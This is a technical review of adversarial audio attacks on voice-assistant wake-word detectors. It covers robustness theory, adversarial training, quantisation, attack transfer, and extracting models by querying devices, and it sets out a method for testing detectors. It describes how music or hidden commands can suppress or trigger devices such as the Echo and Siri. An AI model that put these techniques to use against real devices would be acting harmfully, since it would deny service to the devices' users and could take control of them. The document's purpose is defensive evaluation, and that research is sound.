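In the seven years since 2019, Amazon has had time to update the detector many times and to release new Echo hardware with different microphones and chips. Li and colleagues released their code and demonstration videos, but nobody appears to have published a replication on a current device. The evidence that music can stop a commercial detector from recognizing its wake word therefore still comes from the one Echo they tested in 2019.

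## Why scarce data may weaken a detector, and when an attack carries over

Li and colleagues computed their music on a copy of Alexa's detector that had learned the wake word from 100 recordings, and the music still worked on a real Echo. Scarce data could affect such attacks in two ways. It may make the target model easier to fool, or it may make the attacker's copy a poor guide to the target, which would protect the target. A detector may also be easy to fool because it is small, however much speech its developers collected.

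### Ordinary and robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker changes each input in the most damaging way a set limit allows. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many training examples each kind of accuracy requires.

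They began with an artificial problem that has two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers. The average list is θ for one class and −θ for the other, and every example adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each number. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1. A simple classifier averages the training examples, reversing the signs of those from the second class, and uses the result as its weights w. It labels a new example x by the sign of the score:

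w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ

If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single training example gives an ordinary accuracy of 99%. Weights taken from one example are very inaccurate, but their errors are random, so they mostly cancel over thousands of inputs. An attacker who may change each number by up to ε can prevent this, by moving every number in the direction that hurts the score. The score then falls by:

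ε · Σ |wᵢ|

Noisy weights make this sum larger, and more training examples make it smaller. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples n needed for high robust accuracy lies between two limits, where c and c′ are constants:

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

The lower limit applies to every training method and every kind of model, so a cleverer algorithm cannot get around it.

The keyword spotter in *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) takes in 98 frames of 20 numbers each, so d is 1,960 and √d is about 44. Suppose σ is 4.2, so that one training example is just enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. If an attacker can shift each number by 0.25, about 6% of its random variation, the same classifier's accuracy falls to about 63%. Training on two examples raises accuracy under this attack to about 89%, and training on four raises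 it to 99%.

The requirement thus grows from one example to four rather than 44, because ε² is only 1/16. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with the length of the input but gives no number for a real detector, so a developer with 100 recordings cannot conclude that 4,400 would make the detector robust.

Real detectors also differ from the artificial problem. Neighbouring log-mel energies are strongly correlated, so 1,960 of them amount to far fewer independent measurements. Speech without the wake word does not cluster around a single average. A loudspeaker also cannot shift each energy separately.

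The gap disappears in some problems, including one Schmidt and colleagues analysed in which examples consist only of +1s and −1s. Rounding each input to the nearer value undoes any shift smaller than 1, so a single training example is again enough. Similar rounding greatly reduced the number of training images needed for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference for colour photographs. Log-mel energies vary continuously, as colours do, so rounding them this coarsely would probably remove much of the speech along with the attack.

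### Whether more data helps in practice

In tests on images, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on attacked examples and varied the size of the training set. As they added training images from a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unattacked images stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs in ten classes, one network had enough capacity to classify the training images correctly even under attack, but on new images it was right 87% of the time without an attack and only 47% with one. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) found that two image networks, ResNet50 and MobileNet, were less accurate under attack when the datasets were smaller.

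Evidence from speech recognition is less favourable to the idea that scarce data weakens a detector. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) compared speech recognisers and found that the amount of training data had only a minor influence on robustness, while larger models tended to be more robust. This may still be compatible with the evidence for the idea, because extra data can help a network learn to resist attacks if it trains on attacked examples, whereas ordinary training does little to encourage that resistance.

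López-Espejo and colleagues suggest a lack of training data as one possible reason why a tiny change in the sound can alter a keyword-spotting network's decision, but they did not measure its effect. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same wake-word detector on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 recordings and attacking each version with equal strength.

### Training keyword spotters on attacked speech

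Adversarial training means attacking the network while it learns. For each training clip x with label y, the program searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights w to lower the loss on the changed clip:

min over w of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *VIC-KD*, tested this on four keyword spotters. Two were small enough for a cheap device, and the other two were general speech networks whose developers had pretrained them on other speech. All four then learned to recognize 35 words from about 80,000 Speech Commands clips. The attacker had full access to each network and could change each sample by at most 0.0015, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1.

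| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training: clean clips | Ordinary training: attacked clips | Adversarial training: clean clips | Adversarial training: attacked clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 94.4 million | 97.4% | 0.6% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 94.4 million | 97.5% | 2.7% | 95.8% | 90.6% |
| XVector | 80,400 | 94.5% | 1.4% | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | 93.5% | 0.1% | 93.0% | 77.3% |

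With ordinary training, no network did better than random guessing under attack. With adversarial training on the same recordings, the smallest network classified 77.3% of the attacked clips correctly and lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. A shortage of recordings therefore cannot be the main reason the ordinary version failed.

These changes were made to audio files and were far quieter than those an attacker in a room would use. If the speech in a clip peaks at a third of full scale, the largest permitted change is about 47 decibels below that peak. The quietest music that worked against the Echo was, by the stated levels, only 30 decibels below the voice. A network trained to resist the small changes might still fail against the music. Guimarães and colleagues measured accuracy on individual clips, so the effect of adversarial training on false alarms per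 hour is unknown.

Adversarial training may also reduce ordinary errors. López-Espejo and colleagues cite a keyword spotter whose false alarms and misses both fell sharply after it was retrained on slightly altered clips. In another study they cite, adding a term to the loss that penalized sensitivity to such alterations worked better than retraining, both in noise and at a distance. The review *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) lists adversarial training among the ways to handle varied acoustic conditions. A manufacturer might therefore adopt it without having attackers in mind.

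### Whether small networks are easier to fool

In the table, network size made no useful difference until the networks trained on attacked speech. After that training, the large networks misclassified 7% to 9% of attacked clips, while the small ones misclassified 22% to 23%.

The usual explanation is capacity. Ordinary training requires the correct answer only on the training clips, while adversarial training requires it for every sound within the permitted distance of each clip, and separating all of those regions correctly takes a more complicated function. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) puts this mathematically: the number of parameters needed is inversely proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, so halving that limit would take about twice as many parameters. In the image experiments, Schmidt and colleagues also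 used a network with up to four times as many filters per layer to handle larger changes to the house numbers.

The two large keyword-spotting networks were also trained on far more speech, so the results do not isolate the effect of size. Guimarães and colleagues did not vary the width of a single design, which would have separated the effect of size from that of training data.

They narrowed the gap without enlarging the small networks by using distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The small networks learned to match the large one's internal representations while under attack, with noise, echo and speed changes added to the speech. On a 12-word version of the test, this raised XVector's accuracy under attack from 80.3% to as much as 86.3%, and TC-ResNet's from 79.3% to as much as 83.8%. Part of the gap was therefore due to the training method rather than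 the networks' size. With plain distillation, in which small networks learned only from the outputs of a robust large one, they got only 4% to 7% of attacked clips right.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that less complex models were generally harder to fool on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces, which seems to contradict the capacity argument. Their measure of complexity includes how strongly training restrains the weights, and a restrained model reacts less to each small change in its input. A network with few parameters can still react strongly to such changes, so a small parameter count alone does not show whether a model is easy or hard to fool.

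### Why 8-bit networks look harder to attack

Wake-word detectors usually store their weights as 8-bit integers. According to the review *TinyML Security* (2024), Costa and Pinto found that 8-bit image networks generally resisted four kinds of attack better than more precise versions. The review also cites work by Bernhard and colleagues in which 1- to 4-bit networks performed about as well under attack as 32-bit ones, and it calls quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) a weak defence.

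Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, explain why rounding seems to protect a network. Rounding turns the network's smooth response into a series of flat steps. Within a step, a tiny change in the input has no effect, so a program that estimates the gradient from tiny changes gets zero and can't tell how to alter the input. The team avoided this by computing the attack on an unrounded copy of the network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack. The first four rows are Costa and Pinto's results.

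| Attack | What the attacker uses | 8-bit network | 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | The target's confidence scores | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| Square Attack, small changes | The target's confidence scores | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| Boundary Attack | The target's answers, thousands per image | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| GeoDA | The target's answers, thousands per image | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Projected gradient descent on a copy | 50,000 of the target's answers, collected once | 38.0% | 40.2% |

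Without an attack, all the networks were 85% to 88% accurate. Rounding protected them only from the two attacks that rely on confidence scores. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their method exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, but it lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit and 32-bit networks by almost the same amount. The results fit a simpler explanation, that rounding hides the gradient from some attacks but leaves the network about as easy to fool as before. These results are for images, but an attacker who computes music on an unrounded emulated model would also avoid the staircase that rounding creates.

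Differences in precision may be more useful for noticing attacks. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) describes a defence that runs a speech recogniser at varying numerical precision. A version that combined this with other signals separated attacked from ordinary speech with an area under the curve of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Many chips used for very small models support only quantised networks, so this check would fit better in the cloud than in an always-on first stage.

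### When an attack transfers

For a small change in the sound, the increase in the target's loss depends on the target's gradient g, which describes how the loss responds to each input. An attacker who has only a copy moves the sound along the copy's gradient instead. If φ is the angle between the two gradients and ε is the size of the change, the target's loss rises by about:

ΔL ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos φ

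Two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify appear in this formula. The target must be sensitive, which makes ‖g‖ large, and the copy's gradient must point in a similar direction to the target's, which brings cos φ close to 1. The third is how smooth the copy's loss is. A complicated copy's loss has many small peaks, and the search may stop at one that the target's loss lacks. A simpler copy can therefore be a better basis for an attack. Attacks also transfer better when they push the input far past the copy's decision boundary.

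In the artificial problem with 1,960 inputs, suppose the target learned from a single example, so that its average score on a new example is 1,960. An attacker with the target's weights can lower that score by about 1,690. An attacker who trains a copy on 100 other examples can lower it by only about 360, which leaves the target about 97% accurate. The second attack is weaker because the target's weights contain large random errors from its one training example, and the copy does not share them.

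If the target instead learned from a very large number of examples, the attacker with the target's weights could lower the score by about 390, and the attacker with the copy could still lower it by 360, or 92% as much.

In this model, scarce training data mainly helps an attacker who has the target's weights or its training recordings. Schmidt and colleagues make the same point in their proof, where a single change, computed from the training examples alone, works against every model trained on them. An attacker who trains a copy on other recordings can exploit only what the copy and the target have both learned. If real detectors behave similarly, the music's success against an Echo is not evidence that Amazon had too few recordings.

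Two detectors may both rely on real features of the word. Networks that learn "Alexa" from different speakers all learn to use certain sounds that are good evidence for it, as the "ks" appears to be in FakeWake's analysis. Some of these sounds may be easy to disturb without making the word hard for a person to understand. An attack that disturbs one of them would transfer even between networks of different designs.

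Researchers disagree about how much the similarity between two speech models affects whether an attack transfers from one to the other. *SoK* (2021) argues that the attack's ability to withstand disturbance may matter more. One of its examples is CommanderSong, which hides commands in music. Adding random noise while computing the attack helped it transfer from an open-source recogniser to iFlytek's commercial one. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found that attacks transferred between recognisers pretrained on unlabelled speech by self-supervised learning, and identified this pretraining as the main cause.

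### Does a poor copy hold the attacker back?

The best evidence that an attack can carry over to another model comes from *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The team hid spoken commands in songs and played them to devices from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The commands included the wake phrase, so the songs also had to wake the device. The team had no access to the companies' models, but they could send audio to the companies' public transcription services and assumed the devices used similar models.

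They computed the songs using two models together, a large open-source speech recogniser unrelated to the targets and a small substitute that they trained on public speech and on the target service's responses to about 1,500 queries.

| Target | Commands that worked, general model only | Commands that worked, both models |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Google Home | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
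| Microsoft Cortana | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| IBM, with a simulated device | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All | 13 of 50 (26%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |

The small substitute alone, even with about 5,100 queries, produced only one working command out of four against Google's transcription service and none against Google Home. Using both kinds of model without any answers from the target had the same results. The attack evidently needed both broad knowledge of speech and some information about the target.

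The 98% figure is generous, because a command counted as working if the device carried it out at least twice in 30 plays. Of the 50 commands, 38 worked in more than a third of plays. In tests comparing the method with simpler ones, the loudspeaker was 5 to 15 centimetres from the device, though one command worked on an Echo from two metres. None of the listeners in a survey could recognise most of a hidden command after hearing it once, but two-thirds noticed noise in the songs.

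These results probably overstate how closely a copy must match the target model for a suppression attack to work. A hidden command must make the recogniser output particular words, while a suppression sound only has to lower one score. Li and colleagues trained without any outputs from Amazon's system, and their music still suppressed detection.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) supports the other reading, that copies are already close enough. Its NI-Occam attack on voice-controlled devices needs no queries to the device, no knowledge of the model and no access to its training data, and according to the paper the attack sounds transfer well. Outsiders use the same published designs and public speech collections as one another, and companies use some of them too. This overlap may be enough for the sounds to transfer.

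A second emulation of Amazon's network also shows how much an outsider can do with public material. In *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the highway network that Li and colleagues had used. They took recordings of "Alexa" from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle, other speech from the public LibriSpeech collection, and household noise from a third source. Each training set contained 15 hours of audio, and none of the training speakers appeared in the test set. On test recordings that the team mixed themselves, the detector missed 7% of wake words at 0.1 false alarms per hour and 5% at one per hour.

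That is close to what users find acceptable. Kavalerov and colleagues did not test an Echo, so the result does not show that the copy makes the same decisions as one. They attacked their own network with noise that had to work on any speech, then repeated the attacks on a version whose first layer imitates how the auditory cortex responds to speech. At the same strength, the noise was always less effective against this second version, but it missed 10% of wake words at 0.1 false alarms per hour.

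### Emulated, extracted and public models

An attacker can also copy a model by querying it. Huckelberry and colleagues fed 50,000 images into small devices, recorded only the class each device output, and trained a new network on those outputs. The copies of the ten-class network matched the original's output on about 83% of images.

The closest task to wake-word detection in their study is Visual Wake Words, a two-class task in which the network decides whether a photograph shows a person. One copy was 72.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the original, and agreed with it on 82.1% of images. The highest agreement possible with those two accuracies is 86.4%, so the copy had learned much of what the original gets wrong. Even so, the attack lowered the target's accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4%, a much smaller drop than on CIFAR-10. The team suggests that each answer from a network with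 only one decision boundary reveals less information, and that an attack has to change an input more to cross that boundary. If this holds for sound, a wake-word detector should be harder to extract and attack than a classifier that recognizes many words.

Querying would also take longer with sound. The image tests took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, because the team bypassed the camera and fed data directly into the device. An attacker using sound might play 50,000 clips through a loudspeaker, one every two seconds. If half of them woke the device and each waking kept it busy for another eight seconds, the full set would take about three and a half days, which is feasible for someone who owns the device.

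The attacker also needs suitable sounds to play. Huckelberry and colleagues assumed the attacker had unlabelled examples of the kind the target model was trained on. They used the target model's actual training images. According to *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, Amazon's "Alexa" and Apple's "Hey Siri" datasets are not public, but the datasets for Mobvoi's wake words and Qualcomm's "Hey Snapdragon" are.

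| Attacker's model | What it takes | Likeness to the target | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated | A published design and whatever speech the attacker can get | Unknown until someone plays the attack to the target | Music against one Echo in 2019 |
| Extracted by querying | A device, suitable sounds and tens of thousands of answers | 79% to 84% agreement | Image classifiers |
| Read from a device's memory | A device and a way past its protections | Identical for that software version | Schönherr and colleagues read an Echo's scores but used them to study accidental triggers |
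| Public weights | A download | Identical for the public part | Transfer between speech recognisers with similar pretraining |

### How long secrecy protects a detector

A company can keep its recordings on its own servers, but it ships a copy of the detector in every device it sells. Extracting the detector from one device could therefore expose every device with the same software. Huckelberry and colleagues add that updating the software is difficult or impossible on many small devices.

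Updates to a voice assistant can stop an attack from working. In January 2019, Chen, Yuan and colleagues played Apple's Siri seven hidden commands they had made for other assistants, and all seven worked. From July 2019, the commands no longer worked. The team had removed the wake phrases for this test, so the change affected Siri's speech recogniser and does not show how often Apple updates its wake-word detector.

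Companies can also limit what their services return. *Devil's Whisper* used the confidence scores that came with each transcription, and *ALIF* (2024) notes that most commercial services return only the final text. Withholding the scores makes that attack less practical, but it does not stop attacks that need no output from the target, such as the music attack and NI-Occam.

Retraining a detector changes its weights, but it may not remove the cues that an attack exploits. In the artificial problem, two models trained on many different examples end up with nearly the same weights, so an attack on the old model works almost as well on the new one. Nobody appears to have measured whether this is also true when a company updates a commercial detector. The question matters much less for detectors built with openWakeWord, because retraining the head leaves the public embedding network unchanged.

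## How to test a detector against adversarial sound

A test against adversarial sound compares how often a device fails while an attacker's sound plays with how often it fails while ordinary sound plays at the same loudness. Li and colleagues made that comparison on one Echo, with two people saying the wake word. *FakeWake* tested eight smart speakers but did not repeat its search for near-miss words on the detectors it had retrained to resist them. A fuller test would include both the comparison with ordinary sound and a new search on the retrained detectors, with enough people, rooms and wake-word attempts for the result to apply beyond one household.

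### Describing the attacker

Testers should first write down what the attacker wants, what the attacker has access to and how loud the sound may be. Otherwise two teams can test the same device and reach opposite results because one had the detector's weights and the other had only a loudspeaker.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goals include availability breakdown, which keeps people from using a service, and integrity violation, which makes a model give wrong answers. A suppression attack does both, so testers should report how long the device stayed unusable as well as how many calls it missed.

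A usable description might specify that the attacker owns a speaker of the same type but doesn't have its weights. The attacker spends up to 40 hours searching for a sound, then plays it continuously from two metres away at no more than 60 dBA to make the speaker miss its wake word. The search time matters because a longer search usually finds a better sound. Without a loudness limit, a suppression test would only confirm that a loud enough noise drowns out any voice. Testers should measure the loudness at the device's microphones, since the level next to the laptop playing the sound is a poor guide to what the detector receives.

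The description also has to include how the sound reaches the device. *SUAD* (2025) presents an attack that sends inaudible voice commands through solid materials. A device that passes a test with music played across a room could still fail against this attack. An attacker might also play the sound through the device's own loudspeaker.

### Fixing the threshold and testing every stage

Before playing any attack, testers should use separate recordings to set the detection threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 0.1 per hour, and keep it unchanged during the test. If a developer lowers the threshold after seeing the results, so that the detector misses 20% of wake words under attack instead of 60%, the detector will look more robust but will also wake by mistake more often in ordinary use.

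Testers cannot choose the threshold on a finished product, but the device may change it. For example, the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined lowers its threshold while it plays music or is in a call. Testers therefore need results both for an idle device and for one that is playing audio.

The test should also cover the later stages. Amazon's *Functional Requirements for AVS Products* requires companies that build voice-activated Alexa devices to support the check in the cloud, so a sound that passes the model on the device may still not give the attacker control. For an activation attack, testers should record separately whether the device lights up, whether it sends audio and whether the assistant carries out a command. A light sensor alone can miss uploads, as it probably did with the Xiaomi speaker in the Bochum study.

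A tester cannot tell from the instruction that closes the audio stream alone whether the cloud rejected the wake word. According to Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, the server also sends that instruction after an ordinary request, once the user stops speaking or the server has identified what the user wants. A simple alternative is to follow each attack sound with a question such as "what time is it?" and check for an answer.

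### Comparing the attack with ordinary sound

*Personal Voice Assistant wake word jamming* (Sagi, Sankar and Roedig, 2024) points out that music, chatter and engine noise can impede wake-word detection, just as deliberate jamming can. Testers therefore need at least four conditions: a quiet room, ordinary noise, ordinary music and the attack. The last three should be equally loud at the device.

Each test condition needs both a miss rate and a number of false alarms per hour. False alarms need to be measured in a separate session where the sound plays and nobody says the wake word. A combined F1 score would hide whether the sound caused misses or false alarms.

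A fifth condition, the notes of the attack music in random order, would also keep the mix of frequencies nearly the same.

Repeating the test at several loudness levels is more useful than measuring a single success rate. Suppose the attack causes half the wake words to fail at 50 dBA, and ordinary music has to reach 68 dBA to do the same. The attack then has an advantage of 18 decibels, so it needs only about one-sixtieth of the power. An advantage near zero would mean that the sound works mainly by being loud.

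### Varying voices, rooms and software

The people who say the wake word in the test should not be those whose recordings the attacker used to compute the sound. They should also vary in accent, age and pitch, because an attack may block only some voices.

Recordings of people saying the wake word are useful because testers can play the same ones in every condition, so any difference in misses comes from the background sound and not from how someone spoke. Since a loudspeaker does not radiate sound the way a person does, testers should check the result with a smaller number of live speech trials. They should test more than one unit of the device and use both furnished rooms and rooms with hard walls, where echoes last longer.

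Testers should record the date and software version, but parts of the assistant can change without any update to the device. In *Measuring Acoustic Performance of Voice Assistance*, Berol (2022) gives an example from the certification tests for Alexa devices made by companies other than Amazon, a programme he managed until October 2022. One test sentence asked Alexa to "remind me" to buy a pair of headphones, and Alexa used to add the item to a to-do list and repeat it aloud. After Amazon introduced a reminders feature, these devices answered only that they did not support reminders, so testers could no longer tell from the reply whether the device had heard the whole sentence.

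A similar change halfway through an attack test could look like an effect of the attack. Playing the conditions in random order prevents this, and running the quiet condition at both the beginning and the end shows whether anything changed in between.

### How many calls and how many hours

For a miss rate p, the number of independent calls needed to measure it to within d at 95% confidence is about:

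n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

For a miss rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0009, or about 384 calls. At one call every ten seconds, the test takes a little over an hour. An attack usually pushes the miss rate closer to 50%. At that rate, 384 calls give a margin of 5 points, and a margin of 3 points requires 1,067 calls.

Smaller differences between two conditions take more calls to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, testers need about 200 calls in each condition. For a rise from 10% to 50%, they need only about 20 in each.

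These numbers apply to independent calls. Calls from the same person tend to succeed or fail together, and so do calls in the same room. If each speaker makes m calls and the results of one speaker's calls have a correlation of ρ, then n calls are worth only:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

The table shows what it takes to match 384 independent calls when ρ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration.

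| Speakers | Calls from each | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 1 | 384 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 216 | 8,640 |
| 20 | No number is enough | – |

S speakers never provide more information than S/ρ independent calls would, however many calls they make, where ρ is the correlation between calls from the same speaker. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is 200 independent calls for 20 speakers and 20 for two. Testers should estimate ρ in a small trial before deciding how many people to recruit.

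The size of a false-alarm test is measured in hours of audio rather than in calls. By the formula used earlier for the "hey Claude" detector, 30 hours without a false alarm gives 95% confidence that the rate is below one per ten hours.

A good detector will often fail this test. One with a true rate of 0.05 false alarms per hour, half the limit, would get through 30 hours without a false alarm only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few false alarms gives the same confidence and fails fewer good detectors.

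| False alarms allowed | Hours needed | Chance of passing at 0.05 per hour | Chance of passing at 0.02 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 47 | 31% | 75% |
| 3 | 78 | 46% | 93% |
| 5 | 105 | 57% | 98% |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. If they extend the test whenever the detector fails, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. They also have to use varied recordings, because looping a one-minute attack sound for 30 hours tests the same minute 1,800 times.

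For an activation attack, the corresponding measure is the share of plays that wake the device. If about 300 plays all fail to wake it, we can be 95% confident that the attack works less than 1% of the time. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep replaying the sound.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Three kinds of sound at three loudness levels, in three rooms, at three distances and on two devices make 162 combinations. At 384 calls each, they would need 62,208 calls, or a week of continuous playback. It is better to make 384 calls for each kind of sound at each loudness and spread them over the rooms, distances and devices. That takes 3,456 calls, or less than ten hours, plus any extra calls needed to offset correlation between them. This gives good estimates for each sound and rougher ones for each room.

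Testers who try many attack sounds also need fresh calls for the final measurement. Suppose they try 50 sounds that have no effect on a detector with a 10% miss rate, using 20 calls for each. There is about an 89% chance that at least one sound will appear to cause a miss rate of 25% or more. If they report that result, they will be reporting an attack that doesn't work. Retesting the best sound with new calls exposes the mistake.

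### Letting the attacker adapt

A new defence changes which sounds fool the detector, so testers have to compute new sounds against the defended detector. Replaying sounds computed against the old version can only show that the defence stops an attacker who does not know about it.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. Nearly all the developers had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence, but those attacks were too weak.

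One of the 13 defences protects a speech recogniser by transcribing a whole recording and also just the first part of it, then rejecting the recording if the two transcripts begin differently. Its developers had tested it against three adapted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack almost the same as one of those three, and it fooled both the recogniser and the check every time. To get past the defence, the median change to the sound had to grow only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, or about one decibel. They worked on audio files and had the recogniser's weights.

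Sometimes an attack fails only because it stops too early. One defence combined several image networks, and its developers reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the same defended network's accuracy to 26% just by making each step of the attack three times larger. Running the attack for 250 steps lowered accuracy to 10%, and repeated attempts and a different search method lowered it to 0%.

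Another defence combined the votes of three image networks with different numerical precision, an idea related to the precision checks that some researchers propose for speech. Its developers had reported 13.5% accuracy under attack, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 1.5% with changes to the images that were less than a third as large.

Attacking a chain of stages also requires a suitable objective. Suppose stage i gives a sound the score sᵢ and accepts it above the threshold θᵢ. If the program maximises the sum of the scores, it may settle on a sound that two stages accept easily and the third rejects. A better quantity is the smallest margin:

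G(δ) = min over i of [ sᵢ(x + δ) − θᵢ ]

G is above zero only when every stage accepts the sound, and below zero if any stage rejects it. An activation attack therefore maximises G, and a suppression attack on the wake word minimises it. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent when a better value always means a stronger attack, and they found that many tests of defences used objectives that lacked this property.

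If the defence makes random changes to the sound, the program should average its gradients over many random draws. If the defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the program can substitute a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. If the detector has been retrained on near-miss words, the tester should search for near-miss words again.

Two simple checks can expose a faulty attack. If loudness is unlimited, a suppression attack computed with the detector's weights should always succeed, so a failure points to an error in the attack code. An attack tailored to the defence should also work better than one that doesn't account for it.

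Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own attack. A fixed collection of attack sounds can show that a device is vulnerable and help check whether an update has brought back an old weakness, but a device that resists those sounds may be vulnerable to others.

### What a test on an emulated model can show

Outside testers usually have to compute their attacks on an emulated model. Success there shows that the method can fool a detector of that design, but testers can't be certain it fools the product until they play the same sound to the real device. Failure on the device is also hard to interpret, because the emulated model may have been too different from the real one. If the attack fails even on the emulated model, the attack itself is most likely poor.

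These results are more informative if testers use several emulated models. The models should differ in both design and training recordings. The designs could include, for example, a highway network, a convolutional network and a head on a frozen speech-embedding network. Testers can compute the sound on all but one of the models and try it on the one they left out. If it fails there, it probably depends on details of the others. A sound that works on every model is more likely to work on the real device, although models trained on the same public speech collections may share weaknesses that a commercial detector lacks.

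Testers should also play the same clips to each copy and to the target, and compare the results clip by clip. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of clips on which the two detectors agree, and C is the share on which they would agree if their errors were unrelated. C was 84% for Li and colleagues' copy and the Echo, so agreement on 84% of clips would give a kappa of 0, and agreement on 95% would give 0.68.

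The real device also does not always give the same result for the same clip. If it accepts a borderline clip 80% of the time, two plays give the same result only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Testers should therefore play each clip several times and compare the copy's score with the share of plays the device accepted. Otherwise they may mistake randomness in the device for errors in the copy.

### Tests by the vendor and by outsiders

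The vendor can attack the detector directly instead of building a copy, because it has the weights, the scores of every stage and large collections of recordings. It can also test a new version before customers receive it. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against worst-case attackers. If a competent white-box attack at 60 dBA raises the miss rate only slightly, that is much stronger evidence of robustness than an outsider's failure with a poor copy. It does not prove the detector is robust, because a better search might find a sound that the vendor's program missed.

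A successful attack by an outsider, on the other hand, is direct evidence of a weakness, even if the method is crude. Outsiders also have no stake in the product. The developers in Tramèr and colleagues' study published their defences, and most tried to break them, yet all overestimated how well the defences worked. A vendor testing its own detector could easily make the same mistake, and customers would have no way of knowing.

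An independent laboratory could combine the two by running its own attack program on the vendor's computers, where the program could use the weights, and taking away only the results. Amazon already asks other companies for comparable openness. In its *AVS Security Requirements*, it tells makers of Alexa devices to hand over an unencrypted copy of the device's full software and a report by an independent security expert.

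A vendor could also publish the following without releasing its weights:

- the software version, the test date and the false-alarm limit used to set the threshold
- the miss rate and false alarms per hour at each loudness, for ordinary noise, ordinary music and the white-box attack
- the number of speakers, rooms, devices, calls and hours
- how long the attack program searched, and whether it always succeeded when the loudness had no limit
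- separate results for the model on the device and for the whole chain

The attack sounds should stay private until the vendor has fixed the weakness, because anyone could play them. The rates would be of little use to an attacker. Amazon's researchers treat their absolute false-alarm rates as sensitive, but anyone who buys a device can measure them, as the Bochum team did.

*Test Method and Test Report*, a short document from the chip maker Espressif, lists one false wake-up in 12 hours of music at 55 dBA. Because the document gives the duration, a reader can work out that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.46 false wake-ups per hour. The listed results cover ordinary noise and music, not attacks.

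### Amazon's certification and open benchmarks

Amazon has the best-documented acceptance tests, but they apply to Alexa devices made by other companies. According to Berol, Amazon tests its own Echo devices differently and publishes less of that procedure.

Pinzon (2023), in *An Amazon technical expert provides three acoustic certification-related tips*, describes tests at close range and from further away. They take place in silence, while the device plays audio, and with music, air conditioning or other noise in the room. Testers measure how often the device misses its wake word, wakes by mistake and responds correctly. The device maker runs the tests first, then Amazon or an authorised laboratory does. Amazon's *Self-test Your AVS Device* refers companies without a suitable sound room to one of those laboratories.

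This covers several parts of a good test, including the whole chain, ordinary noise and the device's own playback. Neither Pinzon nor Berol mentions adversarial sound.

The false-alarm test originally allowed at most three wakes during a 24-hour recording. Three wakes in 24 hours are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.32 per hour. Berol says that Amazon extrapolated the 24-hour period from the number of wakes it would accept in a week, so the limit may not describe an ordinary day at home. To save time, Amazon later checked short windows of the recording for detections and reduced it to a much shorter file, which Berol says gives the same coverage. That may hold for detectors that resemble the earlier ones, but a detector with different weaknesses could wake falsely during a passage that Amazon cut.

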